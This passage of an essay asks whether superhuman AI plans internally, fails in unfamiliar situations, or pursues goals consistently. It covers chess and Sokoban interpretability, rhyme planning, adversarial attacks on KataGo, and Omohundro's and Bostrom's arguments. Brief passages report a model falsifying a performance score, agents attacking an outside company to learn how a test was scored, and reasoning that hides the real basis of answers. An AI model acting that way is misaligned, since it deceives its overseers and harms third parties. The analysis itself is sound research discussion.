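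The proof clearly combines known ideas and explores their consequences. We cannot yet judge whether it also transforms anything, because the certificate shows that the theorem is true but not why. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge admitted his earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. If mathematicians eventually extract a short argument and use its central idea on other problems, that would be good evidence of a new concept. If the proof turns out to be an enormous assembly of standard techniques, Lerchner's abstraction barrier could still exist, but it would have done little to stop a machine from proving the Riemann hypothesis.

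### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's puzzles, tests whether a system can learn when nobody explains the task. It consists of simple games, and the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score at launch in March 2026 was about 0.5%.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reports two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which treats every developer's model alike. It scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long game. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models. Both scores come from the same day, so the difference reflects the software around the model rather than further learning.

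The result weakens the claim that language models cannot learn an unfamiliar task unless a person explains it. But people wrote the rules of these games and human players can discover them, so even a perfect score would not show that a machine had learned something people could not teach.

### Experiments that could settle the matter

In the test suggested earlier, a model that knows only the science from before a discovery has to make the discovery itself. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis already resembles this test, because no text available to Claude could have contained a finished proof. But it gives no way to separate the machine's contribution from the human's. A developer could give a model an open problem with no suggested approach and publish the complete record of its work. The developer could also announce the list of problems in advance, so that outsiders could count the failures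 too.

A historical test would reveal more about transforming, since historians know which discoveries changed the rules. Experimenters could train a model on texts with no physics later than 1904, then give it that year's measurements and puzzles. They would have to remove later editions and modern introductions from the training texts, because one footnote about Einstein could give away the answer. Their questions could give it away too. Asking what would follow if light had the same speed for every observer gives the model one of the two postulates of special relativity. The experimenters should also ask about puzzles that the old theory turned out to explain, since a model that proposed a revolution every time would eventually be right by luck.

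Formal mathematics offers a cleaner test. AlphaProof began with human proofs, but a developer could start a prover from the axioms alone and let it introduce its own definitions. A useful definition shortens many proofs. If one took 100 lines to set up and saved five lines in each of 1,000 later proofs, it would save 4,900 lines overall. A prover that arrived at prime numbers this way would have rediscovered a human concept without a teacher. If its most useful definitions matched nothing in the human literature, that would disprove the claim that machines can only rearrange human ideas, at least for mathematics.

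## Does planning happen inside the network or in a search around it?

Schut and colleagues could look for new chess concepts in AlphaZero because its search records the lines it explores from each position and how often it tries each one. A network that planned internally would turn a position or a prompt directly into a move or a word, without such a record. To learn which futures it had evaluated, researchers would have to find them among millions of numbers inside the network. If a superintelligence did most of its planning this way, people could check its plans in advance only if they had good tools for interpreting networks.

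Even an outer search leaves an incomplete record. AlphaZero's search tree contains the value the network gave each position, but not the reasons for it.

### How to tell planning from a shortcut

A system can find a good move in three ways. In *explicit search*, a human-written program generates possible futures and compares them. With a *learned shortcut*, a network picks the move it has learned a search would recommend, without working through possible futures. In *learned search*, a network works through possible futures itself, although nobody programmed it to.

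Researchers cannot tell from playing strength whether a network has learned to search or learned a shortcut, since a good enough shortcut would choose the same moves. For example, in some chess positions White wins by giving up a knight, because a pawn must capture it and White's rook then gives checkmate. A network using a shortcut might recognise that similar positions usually call for the sacrifice, without representing the rook's move. A network that searched would have to represent that move before choosing the sacrifice. If researchers could erase only the rook's move from the searching network's internal activity, the network should give the sacrifice a much lower probability. Search also involves comparing alternatives, so researchers should find other sequences of moves represented inside the network, and its choices should improve when it has more time to compute.

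### Chess without a search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without explicit search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, producing 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. To choose a move, their program computes the network's estimate for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without examining any later positions.

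This player reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3% of those positions were in its training data, so memorisation cannot explain that score. The ratings in the table come from a separate tournament between programs, in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Player | Explicit search | Rating | Puzzles solved |
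|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The network learned much of what Stockfish's search does, but a gap of 412 points remained. It also sometimes failed to finish won games. Its training data gave checkmate in three moves and checkmate in five moves the same 100% chance of winning, so the network could switch back and forth between two winning plans.

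We cannot tell from these results whether the network uses shortcuts or has learned to search. Among smaller versions with the same number of parameters, those with 8 or 16 layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 solved at most 55%. A network that calculated step by step would need many layers, but extra layers also help with other kinds of processing. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a Transformer tailored to chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, this model plays better than their own at a similar size and with less computation.

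### Future moves inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. They left out the program's tree search to find out what the network computes on its own. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in 15 layers.

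Their main method was *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, where it preferred a different move. They then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much this reduced the odds of the winning move. In one of their puzzles, the knight sacrifice described above, the square that mattered most in the middle layers was the one where the rook would later give checkmate.

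The pattern held on average across 22,500 puzzles. Patching the destination of the player's second move reduced the odds enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would have reduced it only to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. This connection is one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, but setting it to zero would have cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple *probe*, a formula that extracts information from a network's internal activity, and it identified the player's second move correctly 92% of the time.

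They selected puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so we can't infer from these results how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does. When he disrupted the squares belonging to one good line, the network often switched to another. He also found traces of the seventh move ahead, counting both players' moves, but his probe's accuracy at that distance was low.

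A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the solution but the final output did not. The network showed the usual signs of look-ahead, but its late layers shifted towards safer play, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When they adjusted the network's internal activity to weaken its preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

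In 97.0% of these mistakes, the part of Leela that evaluates positions scored the correct move higher than the one played. An outer search that only compared the two resulting positions would therefore have corrected nearly all of them.

### Plans in a network that solves box puzzles

The clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning. It had no separate world model, and its designers had not programmed it to plan, but it had a memory that it updated three times before each move.

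Bush and colleagues would call this planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by their consequences, and acted on them. For each square, they trained a probe to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Drawn as arrows, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some examples, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

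The researchers then altered the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and added the internal pattern for the long path. When they added it in the network's last layer, the agent took the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar strength. In a second set of levels, they tried to change the route of a box and succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns.

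The agent's plans also became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps before its first move. During training, the ability to benefit from this extra time appeared at about the same time as the plans. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists mainly of selected examples.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of the network's connections encode how each push changes a box's position and extend a route one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can take over. This is a simple form of backtracking, which programmers often build into search by hand. However, a grid game suits such a network unusually well because each square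 has its own place in the memory. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Why a capable agent must contain a model of its world

The Sokoban network learned part of a world model although nobody gave it one. Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that something similar must happen in any agent that can reliably reach a wide enough range of goals. The condition is:

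$$\Pr(\text{agent achieves } g)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}\Pr(\pi \text{ achieves } g)$$

Here $g$ is any goal built from up to $n$ stages, $\pi$ is any policy, and $\delta$ (delta) is how far the agent may fall short of the best policy. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best policy. The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent must see the whole state, be able to get from any state to any other, and always make the same choice in the same circumstances.

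The proof works by inferring the rules of the world from the agent's choices. Suppose a bridge is open on 30% of mornings, and the agent can reach its goal in two ways. It can press a green button and then find the bridge open on at most $k$ of the next 100 mornings, or press a red button and find it open on more than $k$. An ideal agent presses red when $k$ is small and green when $k$ is large, and switches at 30. A researcher can therefore work out how often the bridge is open by varying $k$ and seeing where the agent switches.

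The method also works for a poor agent. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the agent must press red for every $k$ up to 27 and green for every $k$ from 32 up, so its choices place the bridge's chance at roughly 28% to 32%. More mornings make the estimate more precise. With one morning, we could tell from the choice only whether the chance is above or below 50%, which is why the theorem needs goals with many stages.

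*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. It also proves the result for agents with a narrower range of goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that a capable general agent's internal activity must encode a world model. Their theorem shows that this information can be recovered from the agent, but it does not show that the agent consults a model when it acts. An enormous table listing the right action for every input would contain the same information but do no planning. LeCun may therefore be right that a general system needs a world model, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer his design, in which the model is a separate part.

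Recovering the model could also be impractical. A world with 1,000 states and ten actions has up to 10 million transition probabilities. For each one, locating a switch among 100 values of $k$ by repeated halving takes up to seven questions, so the total could reach 70 million.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Language models produce one token at a time, so the model could instead have looked for a rhyme only at the last word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it finished the couplet with "like a starving rabbit", and its internal pattern for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. As *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts, suppressing this pattern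 changed the ending to "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, which suggests that the model had been writing towards it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turned this into a general test. A model counts as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words that lead up to it. For instance, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Removing the representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying it where a model had failed made "an" more likely. In couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time but seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit the rhyme.

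Finding a future word inside a network does not show that the network uses it to plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to read the coming rhyme at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The probes worked well on the largest models from three families. The researchers then replaced the internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, though with only five pairs of poems the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched. They kept using the last word of the first line to choose the rhyme, so the information at the line break had almost no effect on what they wrote.

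### Reading the words a model has not written

These studies all looked for a particular word or move that the researchers already had in mind. A method published in July 2026 is more open-ended. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$ of the network, they calculated how a small change in its activity would affect the final layer, now and at later tokens, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

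$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]\quad (t'\ge t)$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying a layer's activity by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of the words that this activity tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. The researchers call the method the *Jacobian lens* because a table of effects like $J_\ell$ is called a Jacobian in mathematics.

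*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, describes experiments in which researchers swapped one of these words for another. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens before the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. This is a better test than changing a word the model is about to say, because Claude never writes "ant". Its later layers must therefore have used the substituted animal to look up a different number. In a couplet, swapping the planned rhyme changed the whole line.

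Such patterns make up less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers removed the strongest of them, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and that its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

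Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is to some extent the kind of record an outer search leaves, because long calculations depend on written intermediate results. In the cubic equation discussed earlier, the model wrote $(x+12)(x-5)$ and then answered 5. If someone changed the 5 in that line to a 7 and the model then answered 7, that would show it was using the written line to compute its answer. If it still answered 5, it must have found the answer in another way.

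But the text can leave out what decided the answer. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments in which Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers. The models often wrote explanations that justified those answers, and later work found the same in newer reasoning models. The paper points out that such a model must be considering the suggested answer before it writes the explanation. Each line of the explanation might look reasonable even though none of them gives the real reason for the answer.

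The Jacobian lens provides more direct evidence that models can calculate without writing out the steps. Anthropic reports that it asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As Claude copied the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In another test, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model falsified a performance score instead of improving the system being measured. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. This suggests the model represented what it was doing, although one word is weak evidence of an intention.

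None of this shows how often written reasoning is misleading in ordinary use. Written reasoning is probably most reliable when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. For example, a model could hardly work out a proof of several hundred lines silently and then disguise its reasoning. A decision to cheat, like a short sum, takes very little computation, so the model could easily make it without writing it down.

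### What this implies for larger systems

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce internal planning, so we cannot assume that a superintelligence would plan only where its designers built in a search. An outer search would probably still help. Search raised Leela's rating by 566 points, and it can continue as long as computing power is available, whereas a single pass through a network ends after a fixed number of layers. But distillation like AlphaZero's moves more of the planning into the network, where it leaves no record.

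How far ahead a larger model would plan internally is much harder to predict. Planning increased with size among the Qwen-3 models, but Llama-3.1-70B did not use the line break, while the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did. Architecture and training must matter too, and nobody has shown which aspects of them are responsible.

The tools may also work less well on a system that knows more than its examiners. Researchers recognised the plans in Leela and in the Sokoban network because they already knew the winning moves and the routes to the targets. They can use the Jacobian lens without knowing the answer, but it describes a network's activity in words from the network's vocabulary, so it could miss a plan built on a concept people have no word for.

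## Does superhuman skill hold in unfamiliar situations?

Even a plan that researchers can read in full can fail if the predictions behind it are wrong. Every real system makes some prediction errors, and planning makes their effects worse, because a planner that compares many options tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated.

Suppose a system compares 100 options that are all worth 0, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is typically about 2.5. The system picks the option with that estimate and gets 0. With 10,000 options, the highest estimate is typically about 3.9, and with a million, about 4.9.

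Searching still helps when the options differ in true value. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 options appears to be worth about 3.5 but is actually worth about 1.8. The system could correct for this by halving every estimate, but only if it knows how large its errors are.

In unfamiliar situations, a superintelligent system may misjudge which option is best. Suppose it picks the option with the highest estimated value from 50 familiar options, each worth 1, and 50 unfamiliar ones, each worth 0. Its estimates have a standard error of 0.2 for the familiar options and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.45 among the familiar options and about 2.25 among the unfamiliar ones, so the system will choose a worthless option about 98% of the time. AIXI avoids this mistake because its estimates already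 allow for its uncertainty.

### A tiny average error that is huge in one world

The limit on the ideal predictor's total error grows with the world's Kolmogorov complexity, $K$. For a predictor that only comes close to the ideal, Li and Teng showed, as described earlier, that the extra error on a rare task can be as large as the average extra log loss, $\eta$, divided by the task's share of the training data. A world of complexity $K$ has a share of about $2^{-K}$, so the limit becomes:

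$$S\;\le\;1.1\left(K+\eta\,2^{K}\right)$$

$S$ is the total squared error of the predicted probabilities. A fifty-fifty guess about a symbol that was certain to be 0 adds 1/2 to $S$.

If the average error is a millionth of a bit and the world has $K=20$, the extra term is about 1, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. That is small compared with the 20 that even the ideal predictor is allowed. At $K=30$, the extra term is about 1,000. Any realistic world is far more complex than this, since 20 bits is less than three letters of ordinary text. If the program for our world were a million bits long, as in the earlier example, an approximate predictor would have no useful guarantee.

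Li and Teng also proved that for each of infinitely many worlds, some predictor with the same tiny average error does about this badly. Trained networks, however, may spread their errors more evenly.

An agent faces a further problem because its choices determine which predictions matter. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) accounts for this with a number $\kappa$ (kappa), the largest factor by which the agent's plan makes any particular situation more likely than it was under the behaviour in the training data. The extra term then becomes $\kappa\,\eta\,2^K$, up to a constant factor. The table shows this term for an average error of a millionth of a bit.

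| Complexity of the world, $K$ | Extra term when only watching | Extra term when acting, $\kappa=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,100 | 1.1 million |
| 40 | 1.1 million | 1.1 billion |

Errors this large can build up only over very long sequences, because no single step can add more than 2. The two kinds of rarity also don't always multiply. If a rare world looks like common ones until the last step, the predictor has already learned from the same observations, and the factor $2^K$ disappears. This factor returns once the agent's observations have distinguished the rare world from the common ones. Suwandi proved that infinitely many computable worlds then reach the full product, even when the predictor is computable.

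### From wrong predictions to bad plans

Suwandi also limited how much reward a planner can lose by relying on an approximate model. If total reward runs from 0 to 1 and the planner finds the best plan according to its model, then:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\min\left\{1,\;\sqrt{2\ln 2\;\kappa\,\eta}\right\}$$

Here $\kappa$ has to cover both the plan the system chose and the plan it should have chosen. With $\eta$ at a millionth of a bit and $\kappa$ at 1,000, the loss is at most 0.037, or 3.7% of the maximum reward. With $\kappa$ at a million, the square root exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Cutting $\eta$ a hundredfold through better prediction lowers the bound only tenfold.

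One of Suwandi's examples shows how a planner can consistently choose the one option its model is wrong about. Suppose a system must set 20 switches, each to the left or the right. Every combination has a 50% chance of a reward except all-left, which has a 25% chance, but the model predicts 75% for all-left. If the training data come from random settings, all-left turns up about once in a million episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss. Yet the planner picks all-left every time, which halves its chance of a reward.

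The opposite mistake, underestimating an action, can go unnoticed forever, as with the dogmatic prior. If a system always takes a safe action that succeeds half the time, it will never learn that another action, which it thinks has a 10% chance of success, actually has a 90% chance.

For situations that never occurred in training, $\kappa$ is infinite, so Suwandi's second bound instead uses the probability of entering such a situation. If both plans have a 1% chance of entering one, and $\kappa$ is otherwise at most 1,000, the loss is at most about 5.7%. This is reassuring for a system that seldom enters unfamiliar situations, but a superintelligence doing original research would enter them constantly.

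These bounds compare the planner only with an ideal one that also doesn't know which world it is in, and they average over the possible worlds. Suppose two equally likely worlds reward opposite actions. A tiny error in the model can reverse the choice, which leaves the average reward unchanged but loses all the reward in one of the two worlds. The bounds also assume that the system knows its reward and remembers the whole episode. Ordinary training loss doesn't reveal $\eta$, because nobody can compute the ideal predictor's loss for comparison. Suwandi says the theorems do not explain how any trained network behaves.

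One possible safeguard is for a system to hand control to a human mentor when it expects to do badly, as in Golden Handcuffs, a design by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen. But that expectation comes from the same imperfect model. Suppose outcomes range from −9 to 1 and the model's estimates are off by up to 3% of that range, or 0.3. By Suwandi's result, to hand over whenever the ideal system would, the system should do so whenever its estimate is below the threshold or less than 0.3 above it. This margin causes some unnecessary interruptions, and it doesn't make the system's actions safe while it remains in control.

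### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The best experimental evidence of how badly a superhuman system can fail in unfamiliar situations comes from Go. KataGo is a free Go program that, like AlphaZero, learned mainly by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network about any position, but during a game it could only make legal moves.

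The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. A simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely, so Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the corrected program.

The new attacker exploited a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

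| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 simulations per move, and 10 million would take a good home computer more than an hour. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but more search clearly helped without solving the problem. Presumably the network rated the ring as safe, so the search spent little time on the moves that would capture it.

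Although the attacker beat a program that beats professionals, it was not a good Go player. *Human games*, a collection of games published with the research, includes two in which Tony Wang, a novice, beat the attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. He won even after giving it a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Others have since used the method against several leading programs. Pelrine is an expert, so his results don't show that a beginner could do the same.

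### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, started from positions where a ring was forming. The original attack soon stopped working. But after more training against the improved program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence for longer and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a Transformer. None of the three defences withstood newly trained attackers.

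| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
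| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It made this mistake even though its network receives the moves this rule forbids as input. Finding the attack took about 6% as much computation as training the program it beat.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that the attacker's 65% win rate in the table fell to 27% when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations. The separately trained attacker won 4% of games against the nine-round defence at 4,096 simulations. However, KataGo resisted attacks it had already faced much better than new versions of them, which differed mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it.

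People can handle the variations easily once someone has explained the trick. This suggests that KataGo had learned a way of judging groups that works for the shapes common in its own games, rather than the general rule for when a group is captured. The Transformer result makes the type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training a system against itself, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, but they could not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning.

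KataGo's failures don't show that its skill is an illusion. It beats everyone who plays normally, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, though the program had been public since 2019. The attackers also had the great advantage of practising against a program that never changed. But a planner can be misled by errors in its model even without an opponent, because its own search tests one option after another against that fixed model, much as the attackers tested moves against KataGo, and selects whatever scores best.

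Experiments in smaller games gave similar results. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) compared card-game programs that were almost equal when they played each other. Their results differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, though the exact difference is uncertain because each program faced only one such opponent. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that programs that had learned small poker games by playing themselves did badly when an adversary removed well-chosen moves, and further training did not restore their performance.

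### Judging a system that is better than its examiners

Go's rules decide who has won, so nobody could dispute that KataGo had blundered. Without those rules, examiners would have had only its record of victories and its own estimate that it had a 99% chance of winning. They would face the same difficulty with a superintelligence in most fields. Under the definition in people and years, even a large organisation couldn't check its work by redoing it.

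Examiners can check some results without matching the system's ability, such as a proof in Lean or the yield of a chemical process. But if a policy is meant to produce benefits over thirty years, they will have nothing to measure for a long time. They could ask another AI system to look for mistakes, but it might make the same ones. Wang and colleagues' attacker, which was trained against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without further training. So even if all three programs had judged a ring of stones to be safe, their agreement would have been weak evidence.

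Random tests rarely find rare failures. If a system fails in one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it. If 3,000 random tests find no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. According to Suwandi's results, good average performance is also weak evidence of good performance after a rare event. If an event occurs once in a million episodes, a system with an average error of a millionth of a bit could still have an error of a full bit after that event, equivalent to assigning 50% probability to an outcome that is certain.

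Examiners do better if they search for failures, as the Go researchers did. Their attacker was far weaker than KataGo at ordinary play, so an examiner can expose a flaw in a system more skilled than itself. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that, without training a separate attacker for each system, searches for situations where a system fails. All such searches need a way to recognise failure.

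Examiners' grades can also mislead a system that trains on them, because search tends to find the loopholes in any inaccurate reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the same kind of search discovers superhuman strategies.

A system may also target the test itself. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside company during a security test in July, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Whether or not this reflects a stable goal, an agent's score no longer measures how well it does the task if the agent targets its evaluator.

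### Whether wider training closes the gaps

The usual reply is that these failures come from narrow training and will become rarer with broader experience and greater ability. Li and Teng's theory gives this some support because, as explained earlier, giving a neglected task a larger share of the training data tightens the limit on its errors. Old skills need not suffer much. If the data is 10% new material and 90% old, and the system still comes within $\eta$ of the new ideal, the term for imperfect training is about $10\eta$ for the new tasks and $1.1\eta$ for the old ones. But the shares must add up to one, so a million different task families could each get only a millionth of the data on average.

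Suwandi adds that during training the system must also try the actions it might later choose, because more tasks are not enough if it always behaves in the same way. In the example of the switches, practising all-left in 1% of episodes would increase the training loss from the model's mistake about 10,000-fold, to nearly 0.01 bits, so training would probably correct it. With about a million combinations, the planner might then find another one that the model overrates. The system also cannot safely practise actions whose failure would be disastrous.

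The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go tested this idea in practice. The final version of KataGo could beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker in the series still beat it 42% of the time. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks could help defenders considerably.

Greater ability has mixed effects on these weaknesses. More search made KataGo harder to beat in most of these experiments, but the ring attack that beat the strongest network of 2022 did not work well against a much earlier and weaker one. The earlier network had other weaknesses, but this shows that a system can acquire new ones as it becomes more skilled. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but these laws describe average performance, and KataGo performed well on average despite its weaknesses.

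A general system would have some advantages over KataGo. It could read about the ring attack or change how it played after its first defeat, whereas KataGo's network stays the same between games. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that adapt while an attacker is still learning, and training against a varied population of opponents, but they did not test either. They also think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. Nobody knows how many attacks that would take, even though Go has only a few simple rules and at most 361 places to put a stone.

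## Would it pursue goals consistently?

The Go program KataGo has blind spots, but it always plays to win because its developers trained it only to do that. A general system that learned many kinds of task might have no such single aim. Some researchers still expect that a superintelligence would pursue its goals very consistently and resist anyone who tried to stop it, almost regardless of what those goals were.

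### The classical argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early argument for consistency in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected a system that could improve itself to remove inconsistencies from its choices, because they waste resources. He also expected it to protect itself, guard its goals against change and acquire more resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would appear unless designers specifically counteracted them.

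Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in 2012, with two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

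Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold a strong version of this view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) calls goal-oriented behaviour very likely in a superintelligence, and gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build one with anything like today's methods. By goal-oriented behaviour, Yudkowsky and Soares mean that the system would keep steering events towards a particular result, not that it would have feelings or desires. They argue that a system could hardly finish a project of several years without noticing obstacles and finding ways around them.

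### From consistent choices to expected utility

The claim about consistency draws on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It assumes that an agent choosing between gambles satisfies four axioms, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses to test language models. Completeness means that, for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Independence means that if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. Continuity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it finds some gamble whose possible outcomes are A and C exactly as good as B.

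Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ describes its choices:

$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

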